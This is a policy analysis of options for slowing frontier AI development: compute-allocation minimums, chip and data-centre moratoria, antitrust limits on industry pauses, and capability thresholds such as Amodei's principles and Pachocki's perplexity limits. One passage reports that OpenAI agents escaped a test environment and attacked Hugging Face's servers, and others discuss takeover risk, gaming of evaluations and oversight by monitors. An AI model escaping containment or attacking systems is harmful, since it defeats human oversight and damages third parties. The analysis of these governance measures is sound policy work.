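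Because this limit is a share of the company's compute, it would loosen as the company grew. Alder's 5% share would reach 640,000 H100-equivalents again once the company had 12.8 million, which would take a little over two years if its stock doubled every seven months, as the record for a single site has. The government could raise the minimums in the meantime. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* instead recommends a fixed cap on a company's total research compute, which would not rise as the company grew. It also recommends a progressive tax on research compute below the cap, and a separate limit on single training runs in case companies evade the cap.

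### What the model projects

The AI Futures Project used its own forecasting model to estimate the effect of its minimums, assuming they start when AI reaches the Automated Coder milestone. It also assumed that companies use the remaining 5% of compute for capabilities research, and that safety research speeds up capabilities as much as another 5% would, so capabilities effectively get 10% of compute. On these assumptions, most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak.

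*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* uses a modified version of the same model to estimate how much progress slows when a company loses nine-tenths of its research compute. The estimate is about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times, or about five times slower if the cut comes two years before Automated Coder.

The slowdown is smaller than the cut because the company keeps everything it has already trained. In the model, a system's capability depends on all the compute ever spent on training it, with each operation weighted by how good the company's methods were at the time. Right after a tenfold cut, capability grows at a tenth of its former rate. Researchers still find better methods, though more slowly, and each new operation adds more than the old ones did, so the growth rate partly recovers. If a company cuts its compute by a factor of k, progress eventually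 becomes slower by a factor of N:

N = k^((a + b) / (1 + b))

Here a measures how strongly research output depends on compute, and b measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If they get harder to find very quickly, b is large and N is close to k, so a tenfold cut in compute makes progress almost ten times slower. If they get no harder to find, b is zero and N is k^a, the factor by which research output falls. The median result of six for a tenfold cut corresponds to an exponent of about 0.78.

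Alder's effective capabilities compute would fall by a factor of 6.4, from 640,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. With the same exponent, its progress would be about 4.2 times slower. Adjusting the 80% interval for the tenfold cut to this smaller cut gives a range of 2.7 to 5.3 times slower.

These figures depend partly on judgement. The estimate of how far research depends on compute comes from a poll of AI researchers, and the current pace of software improvement is uncertain. The calculation also assumes that hardware stays constant after the cut, so it leaves out the growth that would loosen Alder's limit. On the other hand, it treats training as one continuous run, whereas developers sometimes start again from scratch, which would take much longer with fewer chips.

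Larsen and Dean modelled a milder rule, under which companies could spend no more than 15% of their compute on capabilities research from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking over, and they would use the time to negotiate something like Plan A or MIRI's treaty.

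### Ways around the minimums

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, grants that companies can readily agree to limits on compute, but considers them "fairly easy to game".

A company could, for instance, use the compute that serves its customers for research. It could train new models on its records of customers' conversations, or an outside firm could use its models to generate training data and sell the data back. The AI Futures Project would forbid companies from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on any data they save while serving customers. Auditors with the same access as privileged employees would check compliance. The group thinks interviews with protected whistleblowers might be sufficient if penalties were harsh enough.

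During a pause, a company could still generate training data and save it for when training resumes. Its engineers could also keep finding ways to run existing models on fewer chips, which would help the company run more automated researchers later. The AI Futures Project calls these the biggest pitfalls of a pause but proposes no separate rule against them.

Safety research can also advance capabilities, and a regulator would know too little about a company's work to separate the two. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the results of their safety research and nearly all the code. A company that used its safety share of compute for capabilities research would then be funding work that its competitors could use for free. But if companies had to publish everything, they would keep their best code out of their safety experiments, making the research less useful. The plan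 therefore allows some exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's design, and lets researchers ask auditors for more. The alternative is to keep the research private and have auditors estimate how much it would help the company build better models.

Larsen and Dean would draw a stricter line, counting any work that makes models more capable as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer. Companies would log and classify every job on their chips, then publish the totals after an independent auditor had checked them. Larsen and Dean admit that they have no precise definition and that many cases would be borderline. How far outsiders could confirm such records by technical means is a separate problem.

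Even if every company complied, a constant share would delay AI progress mostly while capabilities are still low. The AI Futures Project would rather slow the later part of an intelligence explosion, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems can do more of the safety research. Raising the minimums as capabilities grow would help somewhat, but the group would prefer to eventually replace them with a limit on how much risk each company may create.

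### Why shares are harder to abuse than judgements of risk

Under a risk limit, outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe, and the government would restrain any company whose estimate was too high. Officials who disliked a company could put pressure on the assessors, and nobody could prove that a high estimate was biased. Minimum shares would apply the same rule to every frontier company. A company could still bribe officials to ignore a violation, but the AI Futures Project thinks this would be easier to expose, because whether the chips did the required work is a question of fact.

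Equal percentages can still be unfair. A young company with few customers might have to leave most of its chips idle to meet a 70% minimum, while a company with hundreds of millions of users would meet it easily. Officials who set the percentages could therefore choose figures that suit one company better than another. Auditors would also have to use their judgement when researchers asked to keep results secret. The August plan gives officials less discretion than a risk limit would, but does not remove it.

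### Cutting a company's chip supply

The government could also reduce the number of chips a company gets. The AI Futures Project mentions this only briefly and points to the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the government uses the Act to slow AI development.

Officials would not need to decide what counts as safety work, but the company would choose what to cut, as it would under any capacity cap. If Alder lost 360,000 of its million chips, it could in theory stop serving customers and keep all 640,000 that work on capabilities. It would more likely spread the loss, because it needs the revenue. Still, to be sure of getting capabilities research down to 50,000 chips, the government would have to take away 95% of Alder's chips, and most customers would lose their service too. Withholding only new chips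 would be less drastic and, combined with minimum shares, would stop the growth that makes those shares less restrictive over time.

### What the president and Congress could do

The AI Futures Project believes that the US government could already require companies to slow down, although it accepts that some of its proposals may need Congress. A reader commenting on its post replied that no existing law gives anyone this power. Federal agencies have only the powers that Congress has granted them, and no statute mentions compute allocation. Congress designed the Defense Production Act to make factories produce more, not to make data centres do less. The reader also cited *Learning Resources v. Trump*, in which the Supreme Court held that an emergency-powers law did not authorise peacetime tariffs, partly because no earlier president had used it that way. The comment is not legal authority,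 and the case was not about compute, but a company challenging a limit could make the same argument.

A new law would give the rule a firmer legal basis but might take too long. The same reader estimated four to six years from the first draft of a bill to an enforceable rule, by which time AI may well have automated software engineering. Another reader answered that Congress passed laws within days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and during the COVID-19 pandemic.

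Since the November 2026 elections, the main obstacle has been President Trump, who opposes binding AI regulation. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto, however, would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which Wiblin expects to be hard without weakening the bill until it does little. He sees better prospects for narrower measures such as whistleblower protection, which would also help to enforce minimum shares.

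Auditors would also need a legal right of access, as bank examiners have. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has had employee-level access at Anthropic, but other readers of the August post objected that a company can withdraw such access once an audit threatens its training plans.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes a less demanding version. It would set thresholds in advance for the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks. If research passed a threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move compute and staff towards serving customers or making AI safer. Even with these incentives, AI might improve much faster than it does today. The policy would have little downside if the risks never appeared, but officials would have to notice in time that research had passed a threshold. The AI Futures Project warns that by the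 time everyone agrees that AI has automated coding, it may already have passed more dangerous milestones.

### Antitrust law and agreements between companies

Companies could agree among themselves to limit their research compute, but American antitrust law makes this risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they treat price-fixing and plain agreements to restrict output as illegal per se, regardless of the reasons for them. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a coordinated pause could count as an output restriction, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

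Even if a court weighed benefits and harms, it might not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. Felstead concedes that a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but companies that wrongly counted on leniency would face years of litigation and triple damages.

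The legal risk depends on how firmly companies commit themselves. A company that pauses on its own has made no agreement and runs little risk. If each company signed a separate contract allowing the same auditor to tell it to stop, the arrangement would be easier to defend than a direct agreement between rivals, but one company's failed test could still hold back another's product. A formal pact carries the most risk, because the commitments, inspections and penalties that make it credible would also help a plaintiff prove that it exists.

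An agreement on compute shares might do somewhat better in court than a full pause, because it would increase the supply of today's AI services. But it would also delay new models, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could regard limits on the quality or pace of production as output restrictions too. The firm thinks a court would treat companies very differently if they invested jointly in safety research but set their own timetables. Exemptions in current law, such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, give only partial protection.

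Audited disclosures could help companies slow down without a pact. Larsen and Dean hope that once a company can prove it has moved compute away from capabilities research, others will follow. But Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that the US antitrust agencies remain concerned about competitors sharing sensitive information, and how a company divides its compute is probably sensitive. In February 2026, the agencies asked for comments on new guidance for collaboration between competitors. Felstead reports that several respondents asked for protection for joint work on AI safety. He considers a statute the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a legal requirement to stop are not conspiring.

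### The voluntary pauses of 2026

OpenAI voluntarily paused some work in the summer of 2026. In July, about 1,200 of its AI agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Holland & Knight, OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, and suspended work on its next model, Astra. Rodriguez (2026) writes in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI halted its biggest training run for a few weeks while it tightened security and ran more safety tests. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI released it.

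These pauses suspended particular work without capping the number of chips OpenAI could hold or the share of its computing capacity it could use for research, and OpenAI decided for itself when to resume. Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, raised the possibility of companies jointly limiting training compute, but the step Anthropic took alone was to admit outside evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg came closer to an allocation rule when he suggested that Meta might move compute from research to inference, but his suggestion did not commit Meta to doing so.

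Rodriguez doubts companies can hold back for long on their own, because every week of delay gives rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers with a better model. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have allowed the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

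## Halting the construction of new data centres

A government can stop a company from building new data centres by withholding permits or grid connections, which many American states, counties and towns can already do. This is easier than checking how the company divides its compute, which requires auditors with access to its records. Voters also support construction limits. On 3 November 2026, people in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres and chose new restrictions or requirements in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. Other counts are slightly higher.

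### Why people want to stop construction

The most common complaint is about electricity bills. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), by Isabel Nissley, describes residents who were already struggling financially and feared what they would have to cut next. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that large users in Texas have asked for 474 gigawatts of power, more than five times the state's record demand, and that data centres account for about 90% of the requests. The chairman of the state's utility commission expects that much of this demand will never arrive.

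Other opponents object to the sites' effects on their surroundings. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) describes a Kansas measure that imposes a ten-year ban on facilities using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. In Memphis, Black-led groups challenged the lack of public oversight and the pollution from the data centre that Elon Musk's AI company built there. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces the national movement largely to their campaign, which also demanded that residents have a say in what gets built near them.

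A federal bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez adds two national aims, protecting workers and making AI safe. It quotes executives who expect AI to take over at least half of white-collar jobs. It also cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders's office presented the bill as a pause in AI development to keep humanity safe.

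Local campaigners don't necessarily share that last aim. Angela Huffman organised against data centres in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, where nearly 77% of voters approved a ban. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reports that she does not oppose AI in general but thinks the industry has ignored the interests of the communities where it builds.

### The federal bill

Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the US Senate on 25 March 2026, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the same bill in the House on 24 June. It would cover any site where a company develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define. It would also cover any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or racks that can each receive at least 20 kilowatts, whatever the computers are for. An ordinary rack uses about 10 kilowatts,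 so this second criterion would exclude many conventional data centres, but it could cover a large supercomputer used for weather forecasting.

Companies would have to stop building and upgrading these sites, including half-finished ones, on the day the bill became law. The halt would last until Congress passed laws requiring the government to approve AI products before release, preventing AI from displacing workers, and sharing the industry's wealth with the public. Those laws would also have to ensure that new data centres create union jobs, have the consent of nearby communities, receive no subsidies, and do not raise consumers' bills or harm the environment. Congress could end the halt without meeting these conditions, because it can repeal any law it has passed, but nobody could build until it agreed to do one or the other.

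The Senate bill had not moved beyond referral to a committee by 31 August, according to LegiScan's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Ocasio-Cortez's office listed nine co-sponsors for the House version in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Unless this Congress passes them before it ends in January 2027, both bills will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

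### State and local pauses

By August 2026, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause data centre construction, as Aton reported in *Coming to a county near you* (2026). In North Carolina alone, more than 30 local governments have done so since February, for periods of several months to a year, according to Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences*. The table compares the federal bill with the main state and local measures.

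| Measure | Size of site | What stops | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal bill | AI use at scale, or over 20 MW with dense or liquid-cooled racks | All building and upgrading | In committee |
| New York executive order, 14 July | 50 MW or more | Some state environmental permits | In force, with no fixed end date |
| Texas grid pause, 3 August | 75 MW or more | Approvals to start drawing power from the main grid | No public sign by 28 November that it had ended |
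| Texas permit pause, 21 September | Data centres generally | State environmental permits | Ended in mid-November |
| Amendments in nine Ohio communities, 3 November | Typically over 25 MW | New data centres within the community | Approved by voters |

In June, New York's legislature passed a one-year halt on permits for data centres above 20 MW, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed her own narrower order instead (Mondaq, *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*). Her pause lasts until a state agency finishes an environmental study that has no deadline, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026), though news reports often describe it as lasting a year. The order does not affect local permits, and it exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. It might not stop an AI company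 that could pass off a training site as a research facility.

Other governments have considered pauses of different lengths. Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asked the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits, which DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* calls a de facto moratorium. In October, a Virginia senator proposed a three-year halt. Memphis, home of Colossus 2, chose a short pause over a one-year moratorium, according to BD+C's *Memphis opts for short-term data center pause instead of one-year moratorium* (2026).

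Local governments prefer temporary pauses partly because courts would almost certainly strike down a permanent ban on a lawful use of land, according to The Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026). Temporary pauses can also fail. Hill County, Texas, rescinded its moratorium after two weeks because a developer had sued for $100 million and Texas counties generally have no zoning powers. In North Carolina, a developer is suing Chatham County over a planned 750 MW site. The company says it spent more than $11 million relying on a zoning permit it already held.

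The 25 MW limit that several Ohio communities adopted comes from Conserve Ohio, a group that wants to put it in the state constitution in 2027. A 25 MW site could power at most about 18,000 H100s, so the limit would rule out a frontier training cluster but allow many smaller data centres. WVXU expects that Ohio projects that have permits or are already under construction will largely go ahead.

### The Texas pause

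Texas matters more to frontier AI than the other states with pauses. It accounts for a quarter of the AI infrastructure planned in the United States, according to a CNN figure that Bickerton cites in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (2026).

On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to Texas's main grid. The grid operator, ERCOT, postponed its study of how much power the next large users could have. It also stopped allowing data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more to start drawing power. The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) identifies two likely exemptions, for projects in the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's region and for projects that generate all their own power on site. In September, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing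 permits to data centres until ERCOT had finished.

Since the election, Texas has ended the permit pause but apparently kept the grid pause. The environmental agency resumed work on permits by 16 November, before ERCOT had published its findings. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that the agency has issued an air pollution permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data centre. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* notes that a permit to build does not entitle a project to a grid connection, which most of the waiting projects still lack. ERCOT's reports are due by 10 December, and the utility commission plans to discuss them a week later.

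Abbott lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who takes office on 19 January. She has promised to stop all data centre approvals until the legislature sets rules on electricity, water, tax incentives and local participation. The length of the halt would depend on the legislature and the extent of her legal powers (Infobae, *Texas mantendrá congelados los nuevos centros de datos*, 2026). Hinojosa doubts that she can stop projects the state has already approved (Energy News Beat, *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*).

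### What a halt does to frontier training

None of these measures would switch off existing chips, so developers could keep training at their current sites. Where approved projects are exempt, new capacity would also keep arriving for some time. New York's order affects even less of the industry, because the state's nine operating data centres have a combined capacity of only 205 MW, according to *New York's Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses* (Getlen, 2026). That is about a fifth of the power of Amazon's New Carlisle site.

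A developer that cannot get more power can still buy better chips, because its compute depends on both:

compute in FLOP/s = power in watts × FLOP/s per watt

Suppose a moratorium freezes Alder's IT power at 420 MW while it has its original 300,000 H100s. Every two years, a new generation of chips doubles the FLOP/s per watt, as the GB200 did, and Alder replaces all its chips. Later generations may improve faster or slower. Alder uses a third of its compute for a 90-day training run.

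| Years after the freeze | H100-equivalents on 420 MW | Size of the training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 2 | 600,000 | 6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 4 | 1,200,000 | 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 6 | 2,400,000 | 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP |

Alder's training run is eight times larger after six years without any extra power, but the freeze still slows Alder a great deal. If its compute had doubled every seven months, as the record for a single site has, it would have had about 3.2 million H100-equivalents after two years instead of 600,000. That would be almost eleven times its starting compute. The freeze removes only the part of this growth that comes from additional power, a factor of more than five, and leaves the factor of two that comes from better chips.

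A halt also makes growth more expensive. Alder's first replacement costs about $11 billion and adds 300,000 H100-equivalents, because Alder has to remove 300,000 to install 600,000. In a new building, the same chips would have added all 600,000. Alder therefore pays twice as much for hardware per unit of added compute, though it would save the cost of the building and could sell its old chips.

Alder could also triple its training run without buying anything by taking every chip from customers and experiments, so a shortage of data centres might hurt customers before it slowed training. A rich developer could rent sites from other companies. Virginia's 371 operating data centres have a combined capacity of 17,378 MW, but the largest has only 243 MW, so the developer would have to link several for a run that needs a gigawatt.

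The federal bill would also block chip replacement, because it bans upgrading existing sites. Alder would stay at 300,000 H100-equivalents. But the bill does not define upgrading, and technicians regularly replace failed chips, so officials would have to decide whether technicians may replace a broken chip with a newer one. A new building is easier to spot by satellite than new chips inside an old one, so the Department of Energy would have to rely on the inspections and subpoenas that the bill allows.

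### Building in another state or country

A company that cannot build in one state may build in another. Two Republican legislators in North Carolina warn that the data centres their state turns away will go to Virginia or overseas. But Virginia could not absorb them all. Its legislature's research commission found that building even half of the infrastructure needed to meet unconstrained demand would be very difficult. Texas is also restricting grid connections, so a project that leaves one state may wait years for power in the next. Musk responded to Hinojosa's victory by saying that data centres in space looked like an attractive alternative.

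To prevent companies from moving abroad, Sanders's bill would ban exports of chips and servers for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws. President Trump also wants to keep construction in the United States, but his aim is to build more there. On 20 November he threatened companies that build data centres in other countries with "a tremendous tax". Gulf News quotes him as saying that China would otherwise take all the data centres. AP reported in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* that he gave no details and had not yet told his own officials. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, so he would probably need a new law. Days earlier, his administration had begun to require licences for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced American computing power to Chinese companies.

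If Congress passed such a tax while states were blocking construction, companies would have fewer places to build, and Trump's policy would make the moratoria more effective.

### The case for continuing to build

Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, estimates that the industry contributes 74,000 jobs and $9.1 billion a year to its economy. A study for the Ohio Chamber of Commerce estimates past and planned investment in Ohio's data centres at $40 billion through 2030. The Chamber represents businesses that benefit from the projects, but the Virginia estimate comes from the same commission that warned about power supply.

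A construction halt would also limit the use of existing AI, because companies train models and serve customers on the same kinds of chips. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, describe broad bans on new data centres as poorly reasoned and fear that a political backlash will lead to them. They want any policy that slows dangerous research to leave the spread of existing AI alone, or even speed it up. A construction halt does the opposite, because a company like Alder can protect its research by serving fewer customers.

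Opponents also fear that a halt would hit ordinary computing, and they are largely right about the state and local measures. Capital B sympathises with the protesters but points out that virtually every internet service needs data centres. Abbott's audit covered cloud storage and cryptocurrency mining as well as AI, while New York and the Ohio communities based their limits on electrical power. Under those power limits, a bank could be barred from building a large data centre while an AI company could still build a small one.

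Trump's main argument against a halt is competition with other countries. At his November press conference, he said that whoever wins in AI wins overall, and urged communities to make developers pay but "don't shut them off". He has also warned that places that reject data centres will become "backwards and poor", as Fox 2 Detroit reports in *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). A domestic moratorium would not restrain Chinese developers. But American companies could keep training on the chips they have, so they would lose ground more slowly than if they stopped training.

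### Which aims a halt would serve

A moratorium best serves people who want control over what happens in their own town. A community that refuses a data centre avoids its noise, traffic and water use, even if a neighbouring town then accepts it. Refusal also gives residents bargaining power. AP reports that technology companies now promise to take fewer subsidies, keep fewer secrets and pay more to the places that host their data centres.

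A halt can also reduce pollution, unless its exemptions encourage developers to pollute in other ways. According to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, the Texas pause probably exempts projects that generate all their own electricity, which gives developers a reason to install gas generators, whose pollution many Texans already fear.

A short pause in construction is useful for electricity bills while officials write better rules, but it does not reduce demand from data centres already running. Officials can also address the cost directly. Texas regulators have proposed a standard contract that would make each large user pay the full cost of its connection. On 19 November the US Senate passed a bill meant to make data centres pay for the energy they use and for upgrades to the wider transmission network. The bill would also speed up permits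 for power plants and transmission lines to increase electricity supply. But new plants take time to build, and Virginia's commission expects growing demand to raise costs across the system. Where supply is tight, a longer halt could help consumers more than a new contract would until the extra power arrives.

A halt would do little for workers whom AI might replace. Employers could keep using existing models in existing data centres, although a shortage of computing power might make AI more expensive and slow its adoption. Construction workers would lose jobs immediately. The best hope for workers at risk of being replaced by AI is that Congress would pass the protections in Sanders's bill to restart construction.

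AI safety depends on Congress in the same way. A ban on upgrades would slow frontier training more than the state measures, which let developers replace their chips. But the federal bill's safety condition is that the government approve AI products before release, and a model can do harm before then, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during a test. The state pauses have no AI safety condition. According to Energy News Beat, a majority of the Texas Senate supports a bill that would set rules on cooling, water, the grid and tax breaks. If the legislature passes it and Hinojosa is satisfied, she could end her moratorium regardless of how dangerous the next models are.

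## Setting limits on what models can do instead of on chips

A government could let companies buy chips and build data centres freely, but require them to stop developing a model that reaches a dangerous level of ability until they show that their safeguards are good enough. Supporters of this approach argue that a model is dangerous if it can break into computer networks, help someone make a weapon or build its own successor, and that the amount of compute used to build it is a poor guide to whether it can do these things. In November 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI each proposed a version of such a limit.

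### Why compute is a poor guide to danger

A compute limit can miss a dangerous model that needs little compute or forbid a large but harmless one, and it allows more capable models as methods become more efficient. Tenobrus, a pseudonymous METR employee not speaking for METR, thinks these efficiency gains account for much of the recent acceleration in AI research. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Tenobrus as saying that even an imperfect measure of a model's intelligence would be a better basis for pacing AI development than compute alone.

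### Amodei's five principles

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, that the risks of AI depend on how people build and govern it. He opposes a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. But he wants them to slow down. He wrote in his first essay on pacing, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, that an extra year or two spent on alignment before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

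Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei now proposes five principles for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The table draws on Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

| Principle | What the law would do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess the risks when they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they release it, and they disclose serious incidents |
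| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and officials can block a model that poses an unacceptable risk |
| Embedded evaluators | Independent evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's |
| Speed limit | Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors |
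| Pacing | Officials can block the training or deployment of a model that passes a capability threshold if its safeguards have not kept up |

The second and fifth principles both let officials stop a model. Under the second, they would judge each model's risk case by case. Under the fifth, a qualified agency would set capability thresholds and matching safety standards, so a company could work out before training a stronger model which safeguards it would need. Amodei has not suggested any values for the thresholds.

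Diario TI reports that Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute. This fits his view that the danger depends on how carefully companies work. A compute cap would stop Alder and a careless competitor at the same point. Under a capability threshold, Alder could continue if it proved that its safeguards work, which would give it a commercial reason to pay for them.

The power to block training matters because a rule that only delayed releases would not slow development. ChinaTalk points out that a company could keep building stronger models while holding finished ones back for testing, and says American regulation seems to be heading toward rules that only delay releases.

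Some people in the industry distrust the officials who would have this power. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who objects that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the regulators. Le Pogam also fears that the largest companies would write the rules to keep competitors out. Amodei's plan would exempt small companies, so this second objection applies mainly to newcomers that are about to catch up with the largest ones.

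### The waiting period

The fourth principle concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. Companies already do this to some extent. In the full version, a model would build its successor without human involvement. Amodei thinks this may soon become possible and would be dangerous for any company to try. He compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from accelerating out of control.

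For the first 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model, a company could not use it to advance future frontier models. The agency could extend the wait. Safety work would be exempt, so researchers could use the new model to study its own behaviour or improve the company's defences.

The rule would have little effect today but a large effect if AI research became very fast. If Alder takes six months to build each new model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would stretch this to eight or nine months at most, and probably less, because Alder's staff and older models could keep working. But if AI cut the time to two weeks, the same wait would stretch that to between 11 and 15 weeks. Even if training took no time, a chain of models that each built the next could produce only about six generations a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait. Minimum shares of compute for customers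 and safety research would instead delay progress mostly while AI is still relatively weak.

A company might avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps, none of which counted as a large gain. It could also describe capabilities research as safety work. Anthropic is testing a shorter version of the rule, under which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in research meant to improve later ones. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work. The law would need someone else to decide, and telling safety research from capabilities research is as hard under this rule as under a compute allocation rule.

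### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

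log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token. Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity, and a lower score on either means better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.5 would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

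OpenAI measures this on internal code that it keeps out of training. The scores below come from The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). The last column converts each score into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigns to the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
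|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Level below which major abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged | 0.80 | 45% |
| Model that began to solve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Pachocki proposes that companies agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI better. One milestone could be a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes down as it works. He thinks AI could speed up fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, and that safety research might not keep up. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he has not said what the first limit should be or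 when it should apply.

Perplexity has a practical advantage over tests of particular abilities because developers can measure it throughout pretraining, the first and usually longest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A company could therefore stop a run when the model reached the limit, but it might have to finish the model before it could test properly for hacking skill.

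Pachocki acknowledges several difficulties. Companies train and test their models on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief makes the same point. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, and longer tokens are harder to predict. A common test would help, but a company that wanted to keep training would have a reason to make its model look less capable than it is, so the company should not be allowed to choose the test text.

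Perplexity also does not show which tasks a model can do. kv.by's *OpenAI призывает индустрию к единым стандартам оценки и контроля ИИ* reports that nobody could have predicted the score at which new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity would appear. Nobody knows how low the score can go, either. If the next dangerous ability appears at 0.72, a limit of 0.70 will be too late.

The most serious difficulty is that a model can become much more capable without predicting text any better. After pretraining, developers teach models to follow instructions, use tools and reason step by step. thezvi notes that GPT-5.2 predicted text about as well as GPT-4, which was almost three years older, despite being far more capable. If companies had agreed in 2023 not to build models that predicted text better than GPT-4, they could have made nearly all of that progress without breaking the agreement.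 This is presumably why Pachocki wants the limits to include other measurements, but those would bring back the problems of testing for particular abilities.

### Moving resources and regulating whole companies

Under the Institute for Progress's plan, a company whose automated research passed a threshold would get incentives to redirect its resources instead of an order to stop. A false alarm would do less harm than under Amodei's fifth principle, since Alder might serve more customers for a few months but would not have to abandon a model. But the incentives would have to be worth more to Alder than automating its research, and a company that expected to overtake all its competitors might turn them down.

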